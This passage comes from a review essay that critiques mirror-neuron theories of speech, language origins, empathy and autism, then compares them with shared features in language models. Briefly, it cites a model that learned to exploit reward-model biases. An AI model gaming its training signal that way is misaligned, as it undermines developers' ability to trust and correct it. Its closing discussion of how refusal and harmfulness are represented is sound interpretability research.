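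Lorca-Puls, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues (2021), in *Reply*, discuss 134 people with strokes in the left frontal lobe. Damage to white matter near Broca's area explained who had lasting trouble producing speech, but damage to Broca's area itself did not. A patient who has lost only Broca's area may therefore still have working programmes for speech, so such patients are a less decisive test than the two mute women.

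"Understanding speech" is as ambiguous as "action understanding". *Lesion correlates of auditory sentence comprehension deficits in post-stroke aphasia* (Adezati, Thye and colleagues, 2022) linked poor sentence comprehension to damage in part of Broca's area as well as in the temporal lobe. But following a sentence takes grammar and working memory, so a person could hear every consonant correctly and still fail to understand the sentence.

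Hickok co-wrote all three of the patient studies by Walker and Rogalsky, so evidence from other researchers is useful. In 1971 Peter Eimas and colleagues reported that infants distinguish speech sounds before they can talk. Patricia Kuhl and James Miller showed in 1975 that chinchillas can learn to tell "d" from "t". A defender of the motor theory could say that infants are born with some knowledge of speech gestures, but this explanation does not plausibly extend to chinchillas. The chinchilla study shows that hearing alone can support at least some of the distinctions Liberman wanted to explain, though not that it is enough for everything people do with speech.

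### Hearing in the service of speaking

Hickok, whose doubts about action understanding in monkeys came up earlier, thinks speaking depends on hearing more than the reverse. A child learning a word has to find movements that reproduce a sound, and adults use the sound of their own voice to keep their speech accurate. On this account, auditory areas send what a listener hears to the motor system because it helps with learning, repeating and rehearsing speech, and listeners recognize speech largely without the motor system. This resembles toy network A, in which the shared unit responded in both conditions but only moving depended on it.

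This explains why the younger of the two mute women could understand words but struggled to hold nonsense syllables in mind. A 2026 stimulation study, *Sensory basis of speech motor learning and memory*, supports another part of Hickok's account, that speech learning depends on sensory areas. Participants learned to adjust their speech when the researchers altered a resonance of the voice. Disrupting an auditory area or the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position, impaired this learning and its retention. Disrupting the primary motor cortex left retention no different from that of people who received no stimulation. The experiment did not test what motor activity does for someone who is only listening.

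Most defenders of a motor role now claim only that motor areas help when speech is noisy or ambiguous. The motor system might, for instance, predict upcoming sounds and so fill in those hidden by noise. *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* calls the evidence for motor involvement in noisy conditions compelling but leaves it unclear whether mirror neurons specifically play a causal role. *Audiovisual integration of speech in a patient with Broca's Aphasia* notes that some people with Broca's aphasia, a disorder of speech production, also have trouble hearing speech in difficult conditions.

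Hickok accepts some influence of this kind, so much of the remaining disagreement is about its size. Walker and colleagues cite an experiment in which keeping the speech-motor system busy made words harder to recognise in noise. Raising the volume by about 1 decibel, or about 26% more acoustic power, was enough to cancel the effect. They estimate that the 5 to 10% changes in accuracy found by D'Ausilio and colleagues correspond to an effect of similar size. When another team stimulated the same areas while people identified whole words, response times changed but accuracy did not.

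A decibel is close to the smallest change in loudness that people notice. A difference of that size could occasionally determine whether someone catches a word in a loud restaurant, but it leaves very little of the theory that people hear speech using the system that produces it.

### From grasping to language

Rizzolatti and Michael Arbib made the evolutionary claim in 1998. In a passage that *Is Reduced Visual Processing the Price of Language?* quotes, they called the mirror system for grasping "a key neural missing link" between our ancestors of 20 million years ago and modern language. They thought language began with hand gestures, not calls. *The body in language, the language beyond the body*, a 2026 paper, describes the later stages as gestural communication, then pantomime, then protolanguage, a simpler forerunner of language.

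*No Language-Specific Activation during Linguistic Processing of Observed Actions* sets out the two main parts of the original case. F5, where researchers first found mirror neurons, seems to be the monkey counterpart of Broca's area. Mirror neurons also seem to provide parity, meaning that a message counts as the same thing for sender and receiver. If watching a gesture activates the programme for making it, the two individuals already have that programme in common.

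Brains and gestures leave few fossils, so researchers can't test this proposal as directly as the motor theory. They can ask whether the relevant brain areas descend from the same ancestral area, whether our living relatives show plausible intermediate stages, and whether people today retain traces that an origin in grasping predicts better than rival accounts do.

The anatomical evidence suggests a link between mirror neurons and language. According to *From imitation to meaning*, one part of F5 borders area 44, which in people forms part of Broca's area. Cells near that border respond when a monkey sees another make communicative gestures with its face. These responses connect mirror neurons more closely to communication, but they also suggest that speech could have evolved from movements of the face and mouth, without grasping. Even if Broca's area did descend from F5, many cells in F5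 are not mirror neurons, so shared descent would not show that mirroring was the property that mattered for language.

Comparisons with other primates provide some support for the gestural part of the theory. *Birds, primates, and spoken language origins* points out that some other primates can learn gestures, but among primates only humans learn vocalisations through the motor system that controls gestures. Learned communication therefore plausibly began with hand gestures. But macaques have mirror neurons and no language, so later changes must explain most of the origin of language. The 2026 paper accepts this and renames the proposal the "Beyond the Mirror Hypothesis".

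The move from hand to voice is especially hard to explain. *Moving from hand to mouth* says that research has not shown a mapping between producing and perceiving vocalisations in the monkey mirror system. The F5 cells that responded to sounds did so for the noises of actions such as tearing paper, which is very different from matching another monkey's call. Songbirds learn their songs without hands, and some of their brain cells fire both when they sing and when they hear song. Matching sounds to vocal movements can therefore evolve without a grasping system, although it may have evolved differently in our own ancestors.

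*Effect of Syllable Articulation on Precision and Power Grip Performance* lists several traces in living people that support a gestural origin of language, including the left hemisphere's dominant role in both skilled action and language, and activity in Broca's area during grasping. But hands and mouths also work together in eating, which could explain links between them without any contribution from language.

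*No Language-Specific Activation*, an fMRI study from 2007, looked for areas that respond to the linguistic processing of observed actions but not to the actions themselves, and found none. Inferring an evolutionary history from this overlap goes a step further than inferring shared function from shared activation. The overlap could also develop during childhood, with areas involved in action taking on language much as part of the visual cortex takes on reading.

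*Talking hands* states that no proper evidence for the evolution of language from gesture has emerged. That is too dismissive of the comparisons with other primates, though those comparisons support early gesture more than they support a special role for mirror neurons. A rival theory holds that spoken language grew out of a more general system for controlling movement. *Birds, primates, and spoken language origins* points out that the gestural theory, unlike its rival, implies an overlap between the brain regions for gesturing and those for perceiving speech. The lesion studies place speech perception mainly in the temporal lobe, which fits the rival theory slightly better, though the regions could have overlapped in our ancestors and separated since.

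## Empathy, shared pain and autism

Some of the researchers who discovered mirror neurons extended their theory from actions to feelings. In *A unifying view of the basis of social cognition* (2004), Gallese, Keysers and Rizzolatti argued that people understand one another's emotions by replicating them internally, much as they supposedly understand another person's grasp by activating their own motor programme for it. They called this simulation and described it as the brain's way of linking "I do and I feel" with "he does and he feels".

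A feeling has no motor programme in the ordinary sense, so proponents of the theory needed a substitute. For disgust, they proposed the reactions of the inner organs and pointed to the insula, an area of cortex folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. Its front part receives signals about taste, smell and the state of the body. Electrically stimulating the insula makes monkeys move and changes the activity of their organs. In patients undergoing brain surgery, stimulating the front part produced nausea. If seeing a disgusted face sets off some of the same reactions, the observer would feel a little of what the other person feels.

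"Empathy" is about as ambiguous as "action understanding". It can mean recognising what someone feels, feeling it too, or wanting to help. A torturer, for example, may be excellent at recognising what someone feels without wanting to help. In an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the neuroscientist Tania Singer distinguishes empathy from compassion because empathy with suffering brings negative feelings and compassion brings positive ones. The simulation account, according to which we recognise a feeling by sharing it, mainly concerns the first two meanings.

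### Seen and felt disgust

The main evidence came from an fMRI experiment that Bruno Wicker and colleagues, including Gallese, Keysers and Rizzolatti, published in 2003. Fourteen men smelled disgusting and pleasant odours in the scanner. In other runs they watched short films of people who sniffed the contents of a glass and looked disgusted or pleased. Part of the front of the insula responded to both the disgusting smells and the disgusted faces. Gallese and colleagues took this to mean that the insula probably contains groups of neurons active in both cases. As with grasping, fMRI cannot show this, because separate groups of neurons could share a voxel.

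They also cited patients with brain damage, who provide better evidence than brain activity alone because they show which abilities are lost when a region is damaged. One patient, N.K., had damage to the left insula and neighbouring structures. He had trouble recognising disgust in faces and did not recognise it in sounds such as retching, though he easily recognised laughter. He also felt less disgust himself, scoring almost two standard deviations below normal on a questionnaire, while his experience of fear and anger was well within the normal range. Another patient, B., had damage to the insula on both sides. When an experimenter ate some food, spat it out and retched, B. called the food "delicious". B. also ate indiscriminately, including things that are not food.

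Both patients were impaired in feeling disgust and in recognising it, as the simulation account predicts. But there were only two of them, and their damage was not confined to the insula. They may instead have lost some of their knowledge of what disgust is. Someone who no longer knows that spoiled food is disgusting would have trouble interpreting another person's grimace, even if people don't normally recognise grimaces by simulating them. A patient who could no longer feel disgust but still recognised it would count against the simulation account, just as patients who recognise actions they cannot perform count against motor simulation.

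### A partner's pain

Experiments on pain can be neater because a researcher can give two people the same shock. Singer and colleagues (2004), in *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain*, scanned 16 women whose partners sat next to the scanner. On some trials the woman received a painful shock to the hand, and on others a signal indicated that her partner was receiving one. She could not see his face, so any overlap in brain activity between the two conditions could not come from reading his expression.

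The anterior insula, the front of the anterior cingulate cortex (an area on the inner surface of each hemisphere), the brainstem and the cerebellum were active in both cases. The sensorimotor cortex, the posterior insula and neighbouring touch areas, and a part of the cingulate further back were active only when the woman herself was in pain. Singer and colleagues concluded that only the part of the pain network involved in how unpleasant pain is "mediates empathy". "Mediates" is too strong, since the experiment only measured activity.

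The conclusion about sensory activity may also depend on the method. A coloured signal shows that someone is in pain but not what is happening to their skin. Studies that use pictures of injured hands and feet are more likely to also find activity in brain areas that process touch.

Women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires showed more activity in the insula and cingulate when their partners were in pain. Keysers and Gazzola (2009), in *Unifying social cognition*, used such correlations to argue that empathy relies at least partly on the brain transforming what we see into what we would have felt. An earlier review, *Towards a unifying neural theory of social cognition* (2006), proposed that a single mechanism of "shared circuits" covers actions, sensations and emotions.

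The correlations only weakly support this. With 16 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, and a correlation of that size has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.8. Even a reliable correlation could have several explanations. People who describe themselves as empathic may pay more attention to a partner's pain or find it more upsetting, and either could increase insula activity without any simulation of the pain.

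### Is the overlap about pain?

Zaki et al. (2007) were early to point out that the brain may process one's own pain and another person's differently. One's own pain engages brain areas that register where and how much it hurts, and it may also prompt ways of coping that another person's pain does not.

Another problem is that the overlapping areas respond to many things, which makes Poldrack's problem of reverse inference severe here. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 imaging studies in which the anterior insula and the cingulate were among the areas most often active, whatever the task. In people born unable to feel pain, the supposed pain areas of the cingulate can still become active.

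Krishnan and colleagues therefore looked for patterns of brain activity that track how much pain a person reports. They scanned 28 people under two conditions. In one, a device heated participants' left forearm or foot to 46, 47 or 48°C. In the other, participants looked at pictures of injuries to other people's right hands and feet and imagined the injuries happening to their own bodies. Participants rated the pain after each trial, and the average ratings were about the same in the two conditions.

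For felt pain, the researchers used a pattern from earlier work, the Neurologic Pain Signature. It gives every voxel a weight, and the response of the whole pattern is a weighted sum:

response = weight 1 × activity 1 + weight 2 × activity 2 + …

For seen pain they trained a new pattern of the same type, always testing it on a person whom they had left out of the training. They then checked whether each pattern responded more to a participant's high-pain trials than to the low-pain trials:

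| Pattern | High against low felt pain | High against low seen pain |
|---|---|---|
| Felt-pain pattern | 100% | 32% |
| Seen-pain pattern | 64% | 100% |

The felt-pain and seen-pain patterns each sorted all 28 people correctly for their own kind of pain, but neither did significantly better than chance (50%) for the other kind. The weights of the two patterns were also almost uncorrelated across about 104,000 voxels (r = −0.03). The felt-pain pattern relied on areas that included the insula and cingulate. The seen-pain pattern relied mostly on areas active when people think about other people's thoughts, along with the amygdala.

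Two invented voxels show how this can happen even where the activity overlaps completely. Let p be the strength of felt pain and v the strength of seen pain:

voxel 1 = 2p + v

voxel 2 = p + 2v

Suppose voxel 1's response is 2p + v and voxel 2's is p + 2v, where p is a person's own pain and v is vicarious pain. Both voxels respond to both kinds of pain, but weighted combinations of their responses separate the two, since (2 × voxel 1 − voxel 2) ÷ 3 equals p and (2 × voxel 2 − voxel 1) ÷ 3 equals v.

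In the same example, the voxels have a response in common, but the method misses it because the weights cancel it out. If this common response is what makes another's pain unpleasant, a pattern that tracks only one kind of pain will leave out what Singer and colleagues were describing. This concern applies particularly to the felt-pain pattern, which Krishnan and colleagues preferred partly because it does not respond to other negative experiences, such as social rejection. However, they got similar results when they trained a new felt-pain pattern on their own participants.

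The patterns may also have differed partly because heat on the skin is unlike a photograph of an injury. A purely visual explanation is unlikely, because leaving out the visual areas at the back of the brain hardly changed the result. The seen-pain pattern's 64% is not firm evidence that the patterns don't overlap, because it corresponds to 18 of 28 people, which is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 79%.

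I take this to mean that ordinary overlap in the insula and cingulate is poor evidence that observers represent another person's pain the way they represent their own. The experiment leaves open whether the two kinds of pain share something more general, such as unpleasantness or an urge to pull away.

### People who feel it themselves

Alternatively, sharing may be real but uncommon, so that it disappears when researchers average over a group. As many as a quarter of people say they feel pain when they see someone else hurt. Some feel it in the same place, such as their own finger when someone else traps a finger, and others feel it as a general unpleasantness.

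In *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, Li, Racey and colleagues (2025) compared 40 such people with 25 who report no such feeling. An arrow on a screen showed whether the participant or the experimenter was about to receive a shock, and lightning bolts showed how strong it would be. Participants also saw film of the experimenter's hand or foot, which they believed was live, though she received no shocks. Unlike Krishnan and colleagues, the researchers matched what participants saw in the two conditions by using the same films whoever was due for the shock.

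Li and colleagues found no difference between the groups in the overall activity of any brain area. But classifiers were less accurate for people who feel others' pain when using the fine pattern of activity to tell whether a trial involved the participant's own pain or the experimenter's. The researchers conclude that these people's neural responses to their own pain and to another person's have more in common.

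This interpretation is reasonable, but a classifier also makes more errors when patterns are noisy, even if they are no more alike. A more direct test is whether a pattern trained on the intensity of a person's own pain can predict the intensity of the pain they observe. If sharing is largely confined to this group, it cannot be how people in general recognise pain, because the other three-quarters presumably recognise it too.

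### Dulling one's own pain

In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation suggest that empathy for pain is grounded in self pain* (2015), Markus Rütgen and colleagues tried to reduce people's pain with a placebo painkiller, an inactive pill that reduces pain because people expect it to. If feeling pain and empathising with other people's pain depend on the same process, a placebo that reduces pain should also reduce empathy for it.

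In an fMRI experiment with 102 people, those for whom a placebo reduced their own pain also reported less empathy for another person's pain and showed less activity in the anterior insula and the middle of the cingulate cortex. In a second experiment, with 50 people, naltrexone, a drug that blocks the brain's opioid receptors, stopped the placebo from reducing participants' own pain, and their empathy for pain returned to normal.

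This is much stronger evidence than overlapping activation, because the researchers changed one experience and the other changed with it. But participants who took the pill may have learned that the shocks were fairly mild and assumed that they were mild for the other person too. Naltrexone doesn't rule this out, since participants whose pain came back had also learned that the shocks hurt. Such participants would still be using their own experience to understand someone else's, but in a way that is closer to ordinary reasoning than to the direct replication that Gallese and colleagues had in mind.

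The placebo might also reduce unpleasantness in general. Rütgen and colleagues tested this in 2021 with unpleasant touch. The placebo made the touch feel less unpleasant and reduced empathy for others experiencing it, so part of the effect is general. But naltrexone did not block the effect on touch, which suggests that the opioid part is more specific to pain.

The placebo results can be reconciled with the separate patterns. A placebo could act on a response common to one's own pain and other people's, while other activity, which the placebo may or may not affect, encodes whose pain it is and how severe it is. On this view, the two experiences share a fairly important component but do not rely on one common representation of pain.

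### Silencing cells in rats and mice

Animal experiments can go further because researchers can record from single cells and then switch the area off. Maria Carrillo and colleagues, including Keysers and Gazzola, did both in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2019). They found cells in the rat's cingulate that responded both when a laser hurt the rat and when the rat witnessed another receiving foot shocks. Most of these cells did not respond to a tone the rat had learned to fear, so they were not simply signalling danger.

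The researchers also trained a decoder to estimate the strength of the shocks from the cells' activity as the rat witnessed them. The same decoder could estimate the strength of the rat's own pain. This is a shared population code, which Krishnan and colleagues did not find in people. The difference could come from the species or the stimuli, or from fMRI's inability to separate neighbouring cells.

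The team also ran the drug experiment mentioned earlier, in which silencing the cingulate made rats freeze less when another rat received shocks. The rats still froze as much as before when they heard a tone that predicted a shock, so the drug disrupted their response to witnessed pain but left them able to freeze. The experiment did not test whether the cingulate also matters for a rat's own pain, because freezing to the tone measures fear, not pain.

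Silencing the whole area does not isolate its mirror cells, and a drug test of F5 would have the same limitation. Freezing is also a modest kind of empathy. A rat that squeaks when it is hurt hears itself, so it may learn to associate squeaks with pain through the same kind of learning that could link seeing a grasp with performing one. It could then react to another rat's squeaks without any idea of what that rat feels.

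*Hypothalamic neurons that mirror aggression* (2023), a Stanford study of mice by Taehong Yang and colleagues, tested the other half of the claim. The cells that responded both to fighting and to watching fights were in the hypothalamus, a small, evolutionarily old region at the base of the brain. The researchers used a genetic method to tag the cells that were active while a mouse was watching a fight, and could later switch those cells off or on. This makes the experiment far more selective than silencing a whole brain area.

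When Yang and colleagues switched off the cells that respond to other animals' fights, the mice fought less. When they switched the cells on, the mice became aggressive, even towards their own reflection. So these cells are necessary for a mouse's own normal aggression. But Yang and colleagues did not measure how the mice interpreted fights they saw. The experiment therefore does not show whether the mouse resembles toy network A or C, because moving depends on the shared unit in both.

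Few of these interventions tested both sides:

| What changed | Own feeling or action | Response to others |
|---|---|---|
| Damage that included the insula (N.K. and B.) | Less disgust | Poorer recognition of disgust |
| Placebo painkiller in people | Less pain | Less empathy for pain |
| Drug in the cingulate of rats | Own pain not tested | Less freezing |
| Switching off tagged hypothalamic cells in mice | Less fighting | Not tested |

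The human evidence covers both a person's own pain and the pain of others, but it does not isolate cells that respond to both. The mouse experiment does isolate such cells, though it covers only one of the two conditions. A next step would be to tag the cingulate cells that are active when a rat witnesses another's pain, switch off only those cells, and measure how the rat reacts to its own pain and to the other's.

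### The "broken mirror" account of autism

If people understand others through mirror neurons, someone whose mirror neurons work poorly should find other people hard to understand. In the 2000s, several researchers proposed this as an explanation of autism, a developmental condition that involves difficulties with social communication and restricted or repetitive interests. According to the broken mirror hypothesis, autistic people cannot easily translate an action they observe into their own motor commands, so they cannot use their own mental states to work out the other person's.

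In 2006, Mirella Dapretto and colleagues reported influential evidence for a link between mirror neuron dysfunction and autism. Ten autistic and ten non-autistic children watched and imitated emotional faces in an fMRI scanner. The inferior frontal gyrus, the supposed human counterpart of monkey area F5, showed detectable activity in the non-autistic children but not in the autistic children. Autistic children with greater social difficulties showed less activity in this area.

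*Differential mirror neuron system (MNS) activation during action observation* (Chan and Han, 2020), a meta-analysis limited to experiments on watching, lists only five children per group for this experiment. The direction of cause is also unclear. Many studies have found that autistic people look at faces less than others do. A child who is not looking at the face on the screen would show little mirror activity however well the system worked. And if mirror responses come from learning, years of looking at faces less could weaken the responses to faces, so the reduced activity would be a result of the social difference rather than its source.

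In *Intact imitation of emotional facial actions in autism spectrum conditions*, Press, Richardson and Bird (2010) made sure that participants were watching a face on a screen by asking them to respond as soon as it moved. Fourteen autistic and 14 non-autistic adults responded with a movement decided in advance, such as raising their eyebrows. Both groups showed automatic imitation, responding faster when the face made the same movement, and this advantage did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.6).

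A study of this size could easily miss a modest difference between the groups. But the autistic group on its own showed a clear effect (p = 0.001), which seems unlikely if they had a serious problem turning the sight of an action into a motor response. Press and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a deficit because participants who only had to watch could look elsewhere.

Results differ when people are asked to imitate on purpose. In *Motor Representation of Actions in Children with Autism*, Cossu, Boria, Gallese and colleagues (2012) tested 15 autistic children, aged about nine on average, together with 21 children of similar age and 42 kindergarten children. When imitating familiar actions with an object, such as drinking from a glass, the autistic children scored 42 out of 45 and the children of their own age 44. When they had to mime the actions without the object, the autistic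 children scored 30, while the children of their own age scored 43 and even the kindergarten children scored 41. The autistic children were also worse than their age-mates at understanding mimes, for example when they had to point to the tool that an actor was pretending to use.

These large differences show that some autistic children have real trouble with mimed actions. (Scores for actions with objects were close to the maximum, so the test may have hidden a larger gap there.) But imitating on purpose also requires attention, planning and a sense of what the experimenter wants copied. Cossu and colleagues did not measure brain activity, and their claim is more cautious than the original hypothesis. They suggest that early damage to the mirror mechanism might partly cause the motor difficulties, and they consider it unlikely that missing mirror neurons fully explain autism.

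Yates and Hobson (2020), in *Continuing to look in the mirror*, reviewed 17 papers that used brain measurements and concluded that the broken mirror hypothesis had insufficient support. Several of these papers used the mu rhythm, an electrical rhythm over the sensorimotor cortex that weakens when people move or watch movement. An analysis that pooled four studies (66 autistic participants and 51 others) found less weakening in the autistic group when they watched a hand. Two smaller studies of children found no difference between the groups. In a magnetic stimulation study with 32 people in each group, watching hand actions had a similar effect on both. A post-mortem study of the inferior frontal gyrus found that neurons were at normal density but some were smaller than usual. It compared eight autistic people with only two others.

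Yates and Hobson prefer a combination of two narrower theories. In the first, people imitate goal-directed actions by way of the goal but copy aimless movements through a more direct route, and only the direct route works differently in autism. This fits the larger gap that Cossu and colleagues found for mimed actions if we treat a mime as having no goal, although the child was miming something specific. In the second, the mirror system is intact, but the front of the brain does less to adjust it to the social situation. For instance, a raised arm means something different in a lecture than in a supermarket.

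The meta-analysis by Chan and Han is the largest test of the original prediction. It combined 20 fMRI studies in which 284 autistic people and 290 others watched faces, hands or bodies in motion. The autistic group had higher activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus and the left supplementary motor area, whereas a simple deficit in the mirror system should lower activity. In studies without social or emotional content, activity was also higher in the left inferior parietal lobule. An earlier meta-analysis of 13 studies also found higher activity in the parietal lobule, but on the right.

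Chan and Han nevertheless conclude that the mirror system "is impaired" in autism. More activity could mean that the system has to work harder, but it could equally reflect greater effort on another part of the task, closer attention, or a difference in the comparison condition, which was a plain cross in some studies and a neutral face in others. Their statistical threshold was also fairly lenient, and most of the individual studies were small.

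As Yates and Hobson point out, the hypothesis doesn't specify whether activity should be higher or lower, and researchers have claimed both as support. If Dapretto and colleagues had found more activity in the frontal area of the autistic children, instead of none, the hypothesis could have accommodated that result too. Only finding no difference at all would count against it, which is unlikely if a study tests enough brain areas. With ten independent areas and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

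## Why language models use the same features for reading and for acting

Any theory of mirror neurons has to explain how seeing an action activates cells that help produce it, since light reaching the eye and commands to the muscles are very different signals. Language models don't raise this problem, because they take in text and produce text, and one network handles both. Many of their features are therefore likely to be active both when they read and when they write.

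### One set of weights

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its state, and updates this list in a series of layers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update roughly as:

state after the layer = state before the layer + attention + MLP

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Both use weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each layer has its own weights and applies the same ones to every token. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token.

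To write a reply, the software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same weights therefore process both the user's question and the assistant's own words. Markers in the text show whose turn it is, so the model can process the two speakers differently, and some experiments have found separate codes for the current speaker and the other one.

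A transformer also predicts the next token after every token it reads, even in the middle of the user's question, where the software discards the prediction. Much of the computation for choosing a word therefore also happens during reading. We know this from the transformer's design, whereas the mirror neuron debate is about whether a monkey does something comparable while it watches a grasp.

### From many characters to one assistant

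Shared weights allow a language model to use the same features for reading and acting, and training encourages it to. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in books, articles, code and online discussions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only been pretrained. In the story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To predict such a story well, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

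Developers then continue training on dialogues between a user and an assistant. Marks and colleagues argue that this second stage mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the model can already write. If they are right, a feature that helped the model predict that David would put himself first can also help it predict what the assistant will do. Building a separate set of features for the assistant would presumably take more training and bring little benefit.

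Marks and colleagues point out that the assistant could have been "learned from scratch", so the account needs evidence. They note that sparse autoencoders trained on a model before the second stage usually still work well on it afterwards. This shows that most features persist, but not that the assistant depends on them. Steering provides better evidence, because when researchers add features for sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm to the model's activations, the assistant behaves that way. The same features are strongly active on texts about people with those traits.

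The second stage does create some new features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found "harmful request" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that combined the output of older features for particular kinds of harmful content and were active mainly in dialogues with a user. They also studied a model that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. Its features for those biases were active in every dialogue, so finding them active in two dialogues would show only that both were dialogues.

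### The calculation with different numbers

In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, shared activation raised the probability of shared function from 20% to 43%, because it was three times as likely if the function was shared (90% against 30%). For a language model, both figures should be high, because one set of weights processes everything. Suppose they are 95% and 90%:

odds after the finding = 1/4 × 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.264

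This corresponds to a probability of about 21%, so the finding has hardly changed anything.

With the same invented figures, failing to find shared activation would be more informative than finding it. That result would be 5% likely if the function was shared and 10% likely if it was not, so it would halve the odds of shared function and reduce its probability from 20% to 11%. An intervention such as steering could change the probability more. If one of its effects was 80% likely with shared function and 20% likely without it, observing that effect would raise the probability from 20% to 50%.

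Later layers apply the same weights to a feature wherever it is active, so its direct connections are the same when the model reads as when it writes. This is a good reason to start with a probability of shared function above 20%. But this argument relies on the network's design, which is known before anyone records anything, and the recording still adds very little to it. The same connections can also have different effects, because what a later layer does with one feature depends on which others are active.

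### Active features and important features

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues gave an early example of how much a feature's activity can differ from its causal role. On the state-capital prompt about Kobe Bryant described earlier, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. They measured a feature's effect as the change in the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" when the feature was ablated. The feature for California had one of the five largest effects but ranked 97th by activity.

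They had more success with attribution, a quick estimate of what would happen if they turned a feature off:

attribution = activity × effect on the answer per unit of activity

A feature with an activity of 10 and an effect of 0.1 per unit contributes 1, while one with an activity of 2 and an effect of 3 per unit contributes 6. Ranking by activity would put them in the wrong order. On the Bryant prompt, eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also in the top ten by ablation.

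A feature's importance also depended on the question. When the prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects on the answer, "Boston", but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

Anthropic introduced circuit tracing in 2025 to study how features work together, which ablating them one at a time does not show. *Circuit Tracing* describes how researchers train a "replacement model", in which features replace the MLPs, and then trace how active features influence one another and the output. This gives them a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by intervening on that model.

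Lindsey and colleagues intervened on features in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are much better evidence that the model used an intermediate step than an active Texas feature alone would be, although the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside that step.

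The researchers found another feature that was typically active just before the word "Austin" but made the model less likely to write it. Someone who labelled this feature from its activity would probably call it "about to say Austin", which is the opposite of its effect. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they are not sure.

The effect of steering also depends on timing. While writing a rhyming couplet, the model had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break before the second line. Steering these features at the line break changed the last word of the second line, but steering them at other tokens had no effect.

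These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems. Neuronpedia, a website with tools for studying features, has since published replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced circuits for 50 state-capital questions in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, using ordinary neurons instead of learned features.

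*ADAG* (2026) automated the labelling and again found active groups with little causal importance. Its graph for the Dallas question contained many weak groups with labels about other states, and these hardly affected the output. When the researchers steered a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" was 53%, and "Oklahoma" came second with 22%. "Austin" stayed above 95% when they steered several other groups.

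### Features that respond to words and features that produce them

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested the difference between responding and causing on a larger scale. They sampled 100 features from each layer of two versions of Google's Gemma 2, which gave them 2,600 features in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if it passed straight to the model's final step. They then calculated two scores:

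- The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also on this list.
- The output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes a token on the list, after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". It is the increase in (1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size) × probability for the highest-ranked token on the list.

One feature in layer 8 of the smaller model was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering did nothing useful, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

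In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored highly on both, and those that did had somewhat odd effects. For example, steering a "contact" feature made the model write about "lenses", a word that often follows "contact".

Output scores also helped the researchers choose features for steering. On a standard test, using only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the results from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of the larger model and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another, improvements by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The researchers report a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their results with those of an earlier study, which were 0.19 and 0.14.

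The scores are less informative about abstract features. Both scores tended to be low in the middle layers, and Templeton and colleagues took all their features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature for inner conflict need not promote any particular word, so a low output score would not rule out an effect on behaviour. Calculating the output score also involved adding ten times the activity of the most active feature on the prompt, so it measures what a feature can do under extreme conditions.

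Still, the results are a clear reason for caution about labels written from activating texts. Arad and colleagues cite work that found a weak negative correlation between the quality of such labels and the features' causal role. Better rankings only partly solve the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) ranked features by several measures of importance and steered with more and more of them. Beyond a certain number, adding features stopped helping or made the results worse. Some sets that mixed top features with randomly chosen lower-ranked ones worked better than the top features alone.

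### Recognising harm and refusing

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect that the request is harmful, which is something like perceiving, and then decline it, which is something like acting. These two steps nearly always occur together, so a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Earlier researchers had found a "refusal direction" and often assumed that it also encoded harmfulness.

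Zhao and colleagues separated reading from acting in three small chat models, with 7 or 8 billion weights each. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the markers that follow it. The most useful cases were mistakes, such as a harmful request that the model accepted or a harmless one that it refused. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations were closer to those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but closer to those for other accepted requests after the markers.

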